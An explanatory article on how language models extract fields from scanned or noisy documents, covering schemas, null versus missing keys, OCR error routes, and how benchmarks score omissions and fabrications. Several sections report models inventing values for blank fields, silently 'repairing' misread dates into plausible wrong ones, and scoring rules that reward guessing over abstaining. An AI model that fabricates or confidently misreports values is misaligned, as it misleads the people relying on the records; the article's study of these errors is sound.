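# Reliability of language models on noisy input: blank fields, over-extraction and inconsistent formatting

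## From a messy document to a set of fields

Extraction means reading a document and returning the values for a fixed list of named fields. An insurer wants the claim number, date and amount from each claim letter; a hospital wants the patient's name and the reason for the visit from each referral. Until recently, clerks typed these values into a database. Many organisations now give the work to large language models, programs that write text one small piece (a token) at a time. The documents include scans, faxes, free-text notes and call transcripts, and many are hard to read in places. On such input, the models make several kinds of error: they skip values that are there, make up values for fields that should stay blank, take more than the text supports, put values in the wrong field, or write the same kind of value in different formats.

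### The schema and the blank field

Engineers call the list of fields a schema. It gives each field a name, a type (text, number, true or false) and usually a sentence describing what belongs there. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the document-processing company LlamaIndex, uses one schema for each type of document, so the same invoice schema has to work for every vendor's invoices, however different they look. The usual output format is JSON, plain text that pairs each field name (the key) with a value, as in "date_of_birth": "1962-03-14".

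A schema also determines which fields an output may leave out. According to *object*, a reference page for JSON Schema, the standard in which most people write schemas, every field is optional unless the schema lists it as required. An output that lacks a required field is invalid. A field can also be present but contain null, an explicit value meaning that the document has no answer for that field. In JSON, null is different from a missing key, and a text field rejects null unless the schema also allows it. Zhang and colleagues ask for null in every field that the document leaves unanswered, and a null in such a field is a correct blank.

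The distinction matters when somebody has to use the data. The documentation of dottxt, which makes software for structured output, gives the example of a contact record with an optional nickname and a middle name that is required but may be null. A null middle name indicates that the model found none, while a missing nickname could also mean that the model never searched for one.

Conventions differ between providers and between research groups. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide requires developers to mark every field as required, so they imitate an optional field by allowing null. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OCR or Not?*, a study from the software company SAP and Stanford University, told their models to return missing values as empty text. *From Pixels to Structure* (2026) has the same rule for text fields, extends it to illegible ones, and sets true-or-false fields to "false"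 in both cases. Under that last rule an unticked box, a box that the form lacks and a box under a coffee stain all produce the same record. (The choice also affects how an evaluator scores the field.)

### From page to database

The process starts with a page or a recording. A scanner can crop a margin or feed two sheets through as one. Either way, it produces an ordinary image file, and usually nothing in the file shows that a sheet is missing.

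Next, optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the image into characters. For a recording, speech recognition produces the text. Both make mistakes at a steady rate. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) puts the word error rate at roughly 6 to 10% for a recogniser as good as OpenAI's Whisper on recorded meetings. Some OCR engines attach a confidence score to each word, but a pipeline that passes on only the text discards those scores, so the next step receives clean type with a few wrong characters in it. *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) gives an example from another field, in which OCR on a geometry diagram turns the length "x+1" into "x1". The later steps treat the OCR output as authoritative, so the solver works on a different problem.

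A vision-language model, which takes images as input, can read the page without separate OCR. Shen and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on about 1,000 business documents, and the strongest, from Google's Gemini family, did about as well from the image alone as with OCR text. Skipping OCR also removes a step where layout gets lost, but it introduces different errors. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, contrasts the swapped and dropped characters of traditional OCR with the semantic substitutions and spurious additions of vision-language models. Such a substitution is arguably worse for extraction, because a garbled word is easier to notice. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a catalogue of page-reading errors, includes swaps such as "form" for "from", which a spellchecker can miss.

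The language model then receives the text or image, along with the schema and some instructions, and writes the JSON. It has to find the right value among similar ones, and it can take one from the wrong place. In one of Shen and colleagues' cases, the quantity was 3 but the model output 12, from the neighbouring row of the table. It also has to decide whether the document contains a value for each field. The University of Maryland's 2025 course page *Correct and consistent extraction* describes models as generally reluctant to answer "I don't know" when asked to extract data. If the input is OCR text, the model cannot check it against the original page, so an error such as a wrong last digit in a part number is hard to detect because the number still looks valid.

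Many systems add constrained decoding at this point. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the rest, as *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) sets out:

$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in V_t]}{\sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u)}$$

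Here $p_t(v)$ is the model's own probability for token $v$ at step $t$, $V_t$ is the set of tokens that the schema allows at that step, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 otherwise. If the schema requires a number, a letter gets probability zero, however high its $p_t(v)$. The allowed set depends on the schema and on what the model has already written, but not on the document, so the method can guarantee that a value has the right form but not that it is correct.

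Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small open models on 14 tasks, with and without constraints. The constraints raised the share of schema-valid outputs to 100% for every model, from as low as 78.6%. Content also improved in four of the five models; in two of them, prices that had come out as text now came out as numbers. But some content errors remained. On a task that called for an email, one model produced a fully valid output in which the body of the email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of error "wrong answer, valid schema". Larger models make fewer such errors, but a valid output can be wrong for the same reason at any model size.

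Even the guarantee that output will match the schema has exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation lists safety refusals, outputs cut off at the length limit, and category values capitalised differently from those in the schema.

A parser then reads the JSON and checks it against the schema. It catches a missing bracket, a missing required field, or text where a number belongs. A strict parser can also lose good data: in *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), which parses without repairing the meaning of malformed output, a broken output may yield only some of its values even when its content is partly correct. Other systems try again. *Enriching Historical Records* (2025) describes a pipeline in which OCR text goes to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and a record without a required field such as the last name triggers an error and a fresh run, until the output fits the schema.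 That loop stops as soon as some last name appears, whether or not the source contains one. (Required fields can push a model to invent an answer even without a loop.)

The database comes last and stores whatever the parser accepts. Google's *Structured outputs* guide tells developers to validate the values and to handle outputs that comply with the schema but are still wrong. If they don't, someone who queries the table a year later sees only a date in a date column, because the smudge it came from is in an image file stored elsewhere.

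### Kinds of noise

Noise is anything in the input that interferes with correctly reading the values a schema specifies. Some of it comes from poor scanning or text recognition, and some comes from the way people write documents.

- Wrong characters. The part number "KL-840I" ends in a capital I, and a model in Shen and colleagues' study returned "KL-8401". *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) lists t/l, O/0 and a/u among the other common confusions, and notes that stains can come out as strings of random characters.
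- Lost reading order. A form has "Allergies: penicillin" in its left column and "Medication: none" in its right. Software that reads straight across can produce "Allergies: Medication: penicillin none". As *Revise* (2026) points out, this kind of error can ruin later steps even when the characters are right.
- Missing labels. A delivery note carries its number, 4578, under the heading "Supplier Detail", with nothing to say that it is the delivery note number. The model that Shen and colleagues tested left the field empty.
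- Handwriting. A hurried tick lands between the "yes" box and the "no" box. Zhang and colleagues had people check every field on their scanned forms partly because marks can fall between two fields.
- Abbreviations. A table cell reads "8.00 Pcs", short for pieces, and the output gives the unit as "Im".
- Varying headings. One supplier heads the column "Quantity", a Romanian one writes "Cantitate", and a third might put "Shipped". All three belong in the same field.
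- Absent pages. A three-page fax arrives as two pages, and the allergies were on the third. To the model this document may look the same as one whose author had no allergies to report.

Several of these problems can occur on the same page, and they make each other worse. A wrong digit does little harm next to a clear label but much more when there is no other information to rely on.

### A referral with four blank fields

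In this invented example, a clinic scans a one-page referral form and sends it through the pipeline above with a schema of ten fields, each of which accepts text or null. The referring doctor's practice filled in six fields and left four blank. One of the six, the patient's phone number, has a smudge over its last two digits. The practice's phone number, 01632 960500, is in the letterhead.

| Field | On the page | In the output | Result |
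|---|---|---|---|
| patient_name | Marta Lindqvist | Marta Lindqvist | correct |
| date_of_birth | 14/03/1962 | 1962-03-14 | correct |
| patient_phone | 01632 9601, then a smudge | 01632 960500 | misplacement |
| referral_date | 03/06/2026 | 03/06/2026 | inconsistent format |
| referring_doctor | Dr P. Osei (a stamp, no label) | null | omission |
| reason_for_referral | cough 6 wks | Cough for 6 weeks, suspected bronchitis | overreach |
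| allergies | blank | None known | fabrication |
| current_medication | blank | null | correct blank |
| insurance_number | blank | null | correct blank |
| next_of_kin | blank | null | correct blank |

The null for the referring doctor is an omission, because the document gives that information in a stamp at the foot of the page. "None known" is a fabrication, a value for a field that the document leaves blank. It may be the most dangerous entry in the table, since it implies that somebody asked about allergies, when the blank box shows only that nobody wrote anything down. The suspected bronchitis is an overreach. It starts from words on the page and adds a diagnosis that the doctor did not make. Writing out "wks" as "weeks" is harmless by comparison, though a strict text match would mark it as a difference. Fabrication and overreach are both kinds of over-extraction, which means returning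 more than the document supports. Another kind, surplus records, means adding whole entries to a list, which cannot happen here because this form describes a single patient.

The phone number is a misplacement, a real value from the document entered under the wrong field. The clinic will ring the practice instead of the patient. The correct output is less obvious, because a null would discard the nine digits that survive and a complete number would be a guess.

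The referral date is copied correctly. But in the output, the date of birth has the year first and the referral date has the year last, and a program that expects American dates will file the referral under 6 March instead of 3 June.

Every value in this output has an allowed type, every required key is present, and the parser accepts the record. That is a large part of why a wrong value in a valid record is harder to notice than a wrong sentence. Somebody normally reads a sentence, the text around it may contradict it, and sometimes a "probably" shows the writer's doubt. "None known" in an allergies column has no surrounding text and no hedge, and often another program reads it first. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the people in a meeting set their target market at 15 to 35 years and a model returned "25 to 35", which nobody could catch without going back to the transcript. Their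 figures suggest that such cases are common. On 5,000 text records, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced output that matched the schema 99.97% of the time, but only about 82% of its values matched the expected ones exactly, and fewer than half of its records were entirely correct. Some of the mismatches are only differences in wording, because the benchmark counts "United States" as wrong where it expects "American". The schema check passes both these harmless differences and the harmful ones.

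## What a blank means and how errors are counted

The allergies box on the clinic's referral form was empty, so the right output for that field was null. But a null can stand for several situations, and a nurse who finds one in the record would need to respond differently to each.

| Kind of blank | Example | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | The allergies box is empty | Ask the patient |
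| Illegible | A word in the allergies box is under a coffee stain | Ask the practice what it wrote |
| Not applicable | "Weeks pregnant" on a man's referral | Leave it |
| Stated as "none" | The doctor wrote "none known" | Record it, because it is an answer |
| Not looked for | The allergies are on page 3 and the system read only page 1 | Read page 3 |

If the doctor wrote "none known" and the system returns a null, the null is an omission, but it looks the same in the output as a correct blank. A field that the system never looked for is even harder to spot, because the fault is in the pipeline and doesn't show on the page. The software may have stopped after the first page, or the model may have reached its length limit before it got to the later fields.

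Benchmarks mostly test blanks that mean "not stated". LlamaIndex's ExtractBench contains 370 documents (4,869 pages) of 67 types. For its real business documents, Zhang and colleagues leave a field out of the answer key if reviewers cannot settle what it should contain, and accept any defensible reading if there is more than one. These rules are fair to the systems being compared, but leaving out disputed fields removes some of the fields where a model should decline to answer. Other values are deliberately withheld, such as the social security numbers masked in publicly released tax forms. For these, the key expects the masked text itself, "XXX-XX-XXXX", instead of null.

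### Boxes, dashes and crossings-out

Some marks are hard to classify even for a person with the page in hand.

An unticked box beside "Interpreter needed" usually means no. If a form has separate boxes for "yes" and "no" and both are empty, nobody answered the question, and a true-or-false field can record that only if it also allows null. On scanned forms, Zhang and colleagues expect "false" wherever there is no mark, even if this copy of the form lacks the box, and null only when the whole page is missing from the filing. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it records "false" for questions that weren't on the form. For some fields, they accept either false or null for an empty checkbox.

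A dash in a table cell can mean zero (in accounts), "test not done" (in laboratory results) or "none" (on a form). The column heading or a legend may show which is meant, but sometimes the only way to tell is to know the habits of the person who filled in the table. The dash may also be a scratch that the OCR software misread. A practical solution is to state in the field's description what a dash should become.

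Crossed-out text is harder to interpret. If "penicillin" is crossed out in the allergies box, the expected value is null unless there is a correction next to it. But on a line that reads "Mr / Mrs / Ms (delete as appropriate)", the expected value is the title that isn't crossed out. OCR software may also miss the crossing-out and keep the word. The model then receives "penicillin" as ordinary text, so returning it is not the model's error.

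### Null, missing key, empty text and "N/A"

An output can mark a blank with null, a missing key, empty text or "N/A". Empty text works only in text fields, and a database query for nulls usually won't find it.

"N/A" probably causes the most trouble, because a database treats it as an ordinary value. A count of patients with an insurance number would include everyone whose number is recorded as "N/A". Some documents print "N/A" themselves, and in those cases an output of "N/A" is an accurate copy. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026), a public-sector study that extracts course grades and credits, fills every empty grade or credit cell with "N/A" before scoring, to match its answer key. After that step, a cell the model left empty looks the same as one where it copied a printed "N/A".

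Similarly, an empty list could mean "none" and a null could mean "not stated", but Zhang and colleagues score the two the same way.

None of these four forms shows why a field is blank. A schema can record the reason by pairing the field with a second one that allows values such as "not_stated", "illegible" and "not_applicable". Pairing every field would double the number of fields, so this makes most sense for the few where the reason changes what somebody does next.

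### Counting the outcomes

An evaluator scores an output by comparing each field with an answer key. The table lists every combination and its effect under the rules of LlamaIndex's ExtractBench.

| Answer key | Output | Outcome | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a value | the same value | correct value | credit in precision and recall |
| a value | a different value | wrong value | miss in both |
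| a value | null or no key | omission | miss in both |
| null | null or no key | correct blank | credit in both |
| null | a value | fabrication | miss in both |
| a list of records | too few records | omitted records | lower recall |
| a list of records | extra or repeated records | surplus records | lower precision |
| null or an empty list | null or an empty list | correct | no effect |

The "wrong value" row includes misread characters, overreach and unexpected formats. A single misplaced value can be counted in two rows. If a model enters the patient's phone number under next_of_kin, which should be blank, and leaves patient_phone null, an evaluator who compares field by field counts one fabrication and one omission, even though the model read the number correctly.

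Let $c$ be the number of correct values, $x$ the wrong values, $o$ the omissions, $n$ the correct blanks and $f$ the fabrications. The two error rates for blanks are

$$\text{omission rate}=\frac{o}{c+x+o},\qquad \text{fabrication rate}=\frac{f}{n+f}$$

The omission rate is a share of the fields that the document answers, and the fabrication rate is a share of the fields that it leaves blank. Information extraction has traditionally used precision (the share of returned values that are right), recall (the share of the document's values that the system got right) and their harmonic mean, F1:

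$$P=\frac{c}{c+x+f},\qquad R=\frac{c}{c+x+o},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Correct blanks ($n$) appear in none of these three. An evaluator who wants to credit them can use accuracy over all fields, $(c+n)/(c+x+o+n+f)$.

The choice of denominator can change an error rate a good deal. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) defines a completeness rate, which is one minus the omission rate above. Its factual rate is the share of filled output fields for which the answer key also has some value, right or wrong, so it measures fabrication against what the system returned. If 90 of a form's 100 fields are blank, a system that gets the ten real values right and fills nine of the blanks has a fabrication rate of 10% (9 of 90 blanks), but 47% of the values it returned (9 of 19) have no basis in the document. The second figure is closer to what a user of the database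 sees.

An evaluator must also choose whether to count correct fields or fully correct records. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, call these measures field accuracy and output accuracy. If two records have three fields each and one field is wrong, field accuracy is 5/6 and output accuracy is 1/2. On their dataset of personal information, which has 56 possible categories, GPT-5 had a field accuracy of 97.9% but got every field right in only 46% of the texts. If most categories are blank in any one text and the scoring gives credit for blanks, that would also help explain the high field accuracy. Zhang and colleagues instead average over documents, so a one-page form counts as much as a list of 26,725 rows.

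### Three systems on one referral

Suppose three systems process the clinic's referral, which has six answered fields and four blank ones. System A gets all six values right but invents values for the four blanks. System B gets five values right, omits one and leaves the four blanks empty. System C returns null for all ten fields.

| | System A | System B | Only nulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 6/6 | 5/6 | 0/6 |
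| Precision | 6/10 | 5/5 | undefined |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Accuracy over all fields | 6/10 | 9/10 | 4/10 |
| Omission rate | 0 | 1/6 | 6/6 |
| Fabrication rate | 4/4 | 0 | 0 |

System A ranks first on recall, the share of filled fields that a system recovers, although it invented four of the ten values it sends to the clinic. System B does better on the other measures, except for the omission rate. An evaluator who reports only recall will therefore pick system A, which never leaves a field blank.

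Crediting correct blanks fixes this but introduces the opposite fault, because the system that returns only nulls scores 4/10 without extracting anything. Its score depends entirely on the share of fields that are blank, so on a form with 95 blank fields out of 100, it would score 95%.

*Bundesrecht* (2026) shows the size of the effect in a real evaluation. It tests a rule-based parser for citations of German statutes, not a language model, but the arithmetic is the same. The key for the 2,944 citations has only 29 values for *Buchstabe*, a lettered sub-item. The parser gets 99.7% of the rows right for this field when two blanks count as a match, but its F1 is 80.0%, with a recall of 75.9%, when the evaluation ignores rows that are blank on both sides. A parser that never returned a *Buchstabe* would still match at least 2,915 rows, or 99.0%.

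A single number can therefore mislead in either direction, and reporting the omission and fabrication rates side by side is more informative. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, similarly recommends measuring omissions and false additions in such notes separately and never pooling them.

### Two benchmarks that treat a missing key differently

Under LlamaIndex's rules, a missing key scores the same as a null. Each single-valued field therefore counts once in precision and once in recall, and a mistake lowers both equally. On the referral, system A would score 6/10 on precision, recall and F1, and system B would score 9/10 on all three. Precision and recall can differ only on lists of records, so a gap between them is a useful sign of truncated lists. For example, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had 83.7% precision and 26.5% recall on documents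 of more than 50 pages.

Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier evaluations for not distinguishing a missing field from an explicit null. Their benchmark, from the company Contextual AI, is also called *ExtractBench* but is unrelated to the other benchmark of that name. It has 35 documents with human-annotated answers, and its scoring software distinguishes between present, null and missing fields. They call an error an omission when the answer key has a value and the output lacks the field, and a hallucination when the answer key has null and the output has a value. They separate the two because a hallucination can put false information into a database, while an omission loses true information.

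That reason supports separating omission from fabrication, which an evaluator can do without separating null from a missing key. The better argument for the third state is that a missing key may mean the model skipped the field or ran out of room, which would be useful to know when repairing the system. The clinic would not need this information because its database ends up with an empty cell either way, so LlamaIndex's rule seems fine there. The disagreement also has no practical effect on a system that uses constrained decoding with every field required, since its completed outputs have no missing keys.

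LlamaIndex's rule does have an odd consequence. A system that fails to return a JSON object scores zero for the document, but by the letter of the rules a pair of empty braces would earn 4/10 on the referral, the same as ten explicit nulls. (LlamaIndex's own product ranks first on the benchmark.)

Some measures deliberately ignore surplus fields. The three metrics in *From Pixels to Pairs* (Key Recall, Exact Match and Value F1) score only the pairs in the answer key, so an output field that matches no key there doesn't lower the score. This is reasonable because one of the datasets, SROIE, annotates only four fields per receipt, and a model that also returns the cashier's name may be correct. *From Pixels to Pairs* warns against treating these scores as measures of hallucination. It also drops three forms for which the answer key has no pairs, where any field a model returned would have been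 surplus, because the metrics are undefined on them.

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) has 995 test cases built from emails that contain every value needed to fill the schema. A null is therefore always an error, so the benchmark can measure omissions but not whether a model invents values for fields that should be blank.

### When guessing pays

Most of these choices come down to the price of a blank relative to the price of a wrong value. Suppose that a correct value costs nothing, a blank costs $b$ and a wrong value costs $w$. If the system's best candidate has probability $p$ of being right, returning it has an expected cost of $(1-p)w$, and leaving the field blank costs $b$. Returning it is cheaper when $(1-p)w<b$, that is, when

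$$p>1-\frac{b}{w}$$

If a wrong value is ten times as bad as a blank, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. If the two are equally bad, any confidence above zero is enough. If a blank is worse than a wrong value, the system should always answer.

The right ratio differs from field to field. A blank phone number costs the clinic a minute with the patient's old records, while a wrong one might mean a missed appointment. For allergies the ratio is far larger. (Applying the rule also requires a decent estimate of $p$, which is a separate difficulty.)

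The formula charges $b$ for every blank, which fits a clinic where each null sends a clerk back to the page. An evaluator who credits correct blanks charges $b$ only if the document does contain an answer. With $q$ as the probability that it does not, the expected cost of a null falls to $(1-q)b$ and the condition becomes

$$p>1-(1-q)\frac{b}{w}$$

LlamaIndex's rules give an omission and a wrong value the same penalty, so $b=w$ and the condition reduces to $p>q$. For the empty allergies box, $q$ is close to 1, and a null is the best choice. For the smudged phone number, $q$ is close to 0 because somebody clearly wrote a number there. If the key contains that number, even a wild guess at the last two digits has a better expected score than a null. Crediting blanks therefore removes the reward for filling empty boxes, but not for guessing at what is hard to read.

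Other evaluators have set quite different penalties, and not always on purpose. When Tenckhoff and colleagues rank their prompts, a prompt loses two points for a missing value or key and one for a deviating value or an extra key. Here $b=2$ and $w=1$, which favors a prompt that makes the model fill in every field, however unsure it is. They justify the double penalty by saying that somebody has to supply the missing information later. But elsewhere in the same paper, they argue that a missing key is often less severe than a wrong value, which can silently corrupt later steps. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026), a study of heart-scan reports, also holds that adding a value absent from the report is worse than missing a real one. That seems the better default for medical records, where a reader can at least notice a gap and ask about it. Neither weighting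 tells a developer much about a different application, so it makes sense to write down $b$ and $w$ before choosing a benchmark.

### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

Evaluation scores also influence which models companies build and release. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason models still state falsehoods with confidence. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They prove that under such scoring the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, because abstaining earns zero and at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. They compare models to students who never leave an exam question blank.

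"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for abstaining, but admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains errors.

Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to tell the model how many. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error loses $L$, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds $L/(1+L)$. This is the threshold from the previous section in another form: compared with a right answer, abstaining forgoes 1 point and an error forgoes $1+L$, so $b=1$ and $w=1+L$. A deduction of 9 gives 0.9. (The 2025 paper lists a deduction of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

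The *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment with four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each answered 4,326 factual questions with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy; Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. But when one point was deducted for each error, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at deductions of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than the zero they would have scored by answering nothing.

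This is good evidence that the choice of metric can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but weaker evidence that past scoring caused today's models to guess, because the experiment involved no training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly points out that the 2025 paper names both a lack of knowledge and the reward for answering as causes but does not separate them empirically.

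*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the argument altogether. It holds that a language model can only generate text and cannot choose to withhold an answer, so it always does what OpenAI calls guessing, and changing the rewards would not help. The *Nature* experiment counts against this, since the models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher. Whatever happens inside the model, abstentions such as "I don't know" or null are also generated text, and instructions can change how often it produces them.

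Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. To measure how readily these systems abstain as sold, it does not tell them that it deducts four points for an error, which implies a threshold of 0.8.

The argument applies only partly to extraction, because null is often the correct value for a field, whereas "I don't know" is never the correct answer to a trivia question. A benchmark that credits correct blanks already removes some of the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe, but one that measures only recall on filled fields leaves all of it in place. Deducting points for errors also cannot teach a model to distinguish "the document has no answer" from "there is an answer but the system cannot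 read it", because the same null covers both. The schema would need a separate value for each.

### Errors in the answer keys

All of these measures assume the answer key is right. Goh and Mueller, who work for Cleanlab, examined public benchmarks for structured output after noticing that many apparent model errors were mistakes in the key. They report that every benchmark they examined was full of wrong or inconsistent answers. In FIRE, a dataset of financial texts, annotators had extracted an item in one example and left out an equivalent item in another. Goh and Mueller also found many errors in datasets of lease contracts and personal information.

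Cleanlab sells software that detects such errors, and Goh and Mueller used it for the audit. They give examples but no error rate, so their claim is hard to assess on its own. Their corrected version of FIRE also drops five ambiguous categories and merges two others, which makes the answer key cleaner but also makes the task easier.

However, other groups have found similar problems in their own data. In *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark of form-like documents, there were 91 documents (5% of the total) on which none of the 18 models got a perfect score, and the paper attributes this largely to annotation errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* audited 98 clinicians' notes against transcripts of the consultations. Its audit tool flagged 7 to 11 material discrepancies in each note. To create blanks they could be sure of, the researchers also tried to remove facts completely from records,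 but 44% of the attempts failed their check.

Answer keys are especially prone to errors in blank fields, because an annotator who overlooks a value records a null. LlamaIndex's key may contain such errors. A person reviewed every field in the scanned forms, but for the other real documents, a null goes into the key if all the extraction systems agree on it, and human reviewers look mainly at the disputed fields. If every system overlooked a value, the key would wrongly list that field as blank, and a later model that found the value would lose points for fabrication. If 2% of the nulls in a key are oversights, a perfect system will show a fabrication rate of 2%.

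## How recognition errors reach the fields

When a language model receives only OCR text, an evaluator can mark a value wrong even if the model copied it perfectly from that text, because the answer key records what is on the page. How OCR errors affect the fields depends on which characters are wrong and what the model does with them.

Zahra Anvari of Westcliff University ran the most detailed test of this arrangement, *From Pixels to Pairs*, in September 2026. She gave five open models the same documents in four versions: clean text built from the datasets' annotations, and the output of three OCR engines (PaddleOCR, EasyOCR and Tesseract). The models were Gemma 2B and 7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA 3-8B. The "B" stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The documents were 47 scanned forms from the FUNSD dataset, 347 short receipts from SROIE and 100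 itemised receipts from CORD. The prompt template, settings and scoring were the same for all four versions, so any difference in score comes from the text. The benchmark has 17,688 runs, each of one model on one document, including the tests with worked examples in the prompt.

### Finding a field and copying its value

Anvari uses three measures. For a document with $N$ key-value pairs in the answer key, let $k$ be the number of those keys that appear in the output, and $m$ the number that appear with exactly the right value. Then

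$$\text{Key Recall}=\frac{k}{N},\qquad \text{Exact Match}=\frac{m}{N},\qquad \text{Value F1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_{1,i}$$

where $F_{1,i}$ measures how many words the returned value shares with the right one, and is zero if the key is missing. On one receipt, PaddleOCR turned the company name "OLIVE9 PHARMACY SDN BHD" into "YLIVE9 PHARMACY SDN BHD", and Qwen2.5-7B copied the error. This field counts fully towards Key Recall and not at all towards Exact Match. Three of its four words are right, so its Value F1 is 0.75. A date is usually a single word, so one wrong digit in it brings Value F1 down to zero as well.

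The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B without worked examples, with Key Recall first and Exact Match second.

| Text | Short receipts (SROIE) | Itemised receipts (CORD) | Forms (FUNSD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9950 / 0.6866 | 0.9045 / 0.8736 | 0.6332 / 0.5040 |
| PaddleOCR | 0.9935 / 0.5742 | 0.6927 / 0.4855 | 0.5703 / 0.2477 |
| EasyOCR | 0.9870 / 0.4236 | 0.5176 / 0.2698 | 0.3841 / 0.0582 |
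| Tesseract | 0.9388 / 0.4330 | 0.2733 / 0.1469 | 0.3546 / 0.1080 |

On the short receipts, PaddleOCR's errors barely change Key Recall but lower Exact Match by 11 points. Key Recall stays stable partly because the prompt names the four fields (company, address, date and total), so a model that follows it returns all four keys however badly OCR has damaged the values. (Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3-8B still missed many of the keys, even on clean text.) Most database pipelines also supply the field names in a schema, so Key Recall would reveal very little about OCR damage there. Even on clean text, nearly a third of the values fail to match exactly.

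On the forms and the itemised receipts, the model has to find the keys itself, and Key Recall and Exact Match can move in opposite directions. Mistral-7B's Key Recall on the forms rises from 0.5850 on clean text to 0.6403 on PaddleOCR's text, while its Exact Match falls from 0.4627 to 0.2924. Four of the five models find more keys in PaddleOCR's version, so an evaluator who looked only at Key Recall would conclude that OCR had helped. One possible reason for the increase is that PaddleOCR puts each piece of text it detects on its own line, which may make labels easier to pick out, whereas the clean version joins all the text on a printed line with spaces.

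The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate, the share of characters that someone would have to change, add or delete to get the right text. PaddleOCR's rate on the short receipts is 31%, but Anvari compares the whole text in sequence, so a block that the engine read perfectly and put in a different place also counts as errors. These rates therefore can't be compared with the few per cent that a vendor might quote for misread characters.

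### Four ways an error gets through

Anvari traces four routes from an OCR error to a wrong field, each with one document that Qwen2.5-7B processed from PaddleOCR's text.

The OCR engine can lose or damage a label. On a laboratory form, PaddleOCR dropped the label "TA #" but kept the number beside it, T07281A. The model left the field out because nothing in the text connected the number to that label. On the same form, "CONDITION OF SHIPMENT" became "CONDTTION OF SHIMENT". The benchmark ignores differences in capitals and punctuation but otherwise requires keys to match exactly, so a model that copies a misspelled label also gets no credit for the field. A fixed schema avoids misspelled keys because it supplies them, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing labels.

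A recognition error can also damage the value and leave the label intact, as with the pharmacy's name. The model copies the text it was given, and the result often looks damaged. For example, the condition of the shipment, printed as "GOOD BROKEN LEAKED", came out as "ODDEROKEN IZAFED". A reviewer who sees that will check the scan.

An error in reading order can make several values wrong even when every character is correct. One café receipt lists four items at 25.000, 28.000, 28.000 and 7.000, with a total of 88.000. PaddleOCR put the first price before the first item, so every item was followed by the price of the next one, and the last item, a sweet cheese bread, was followed by the total. Three of the four items ended up with the wrong price, and the second was right only because the next item cost the same. Searching the text for each price would not catch these errors, because all the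 prices appear on the receipt. Layout errors like this can be very common in tables. Bäcker-Peral, Meursault and Severen (2026), in *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data*, found that standard OCR damaged the structure of 61.4% of their tables of early vehicle registrations so badly that they were unusable without substantial repair. With a pipeline that gave the page images to a multimodal model, the figure was 0.35%.

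In the fourth route, the model repairs misread text incorrectly. PaddleOCR read the date 7/6/2016 on one receipt as "7/0z018". The model returned the right date from the clean text but 7/02/2018 from the OCR text.

This is the worst of the four for a reviewer because the repair removes the only sign of an error. If the model had copied "7/0z018", a date column would have rejected it and somebody would have checked the receipt. Instead the model returned 7/02/2018, a valid date in the expected format but almost two years off. Constrained decoding could make such repairs more common. If the schema permits only well-formed dates, the model cannot return the damaged string and has to produce some date unless the field also allows null.

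OCR software can produce a plausible error on its own. In an example from *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, OCR turned the name of the Visigothic king Liuva II into "Liuva 11", and a question-answering system repeated it as fact. A check against the OCR text would find that wrong value there, whereas the date 7/02/2018 is in neither the OCR text nor the receipt.

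Anvari found these cases by inspecting outputs and did not count them, so it isn't known how often each route occurs.

### A different best model

Anvari compared models across three datasets, three OCR engines and three measures, for 27 combinations in all. In 10 of them, the best model on clean text was not the best on OCR text, so a leaderboard of clean-text scores may not show which model will do best on scanned documents.

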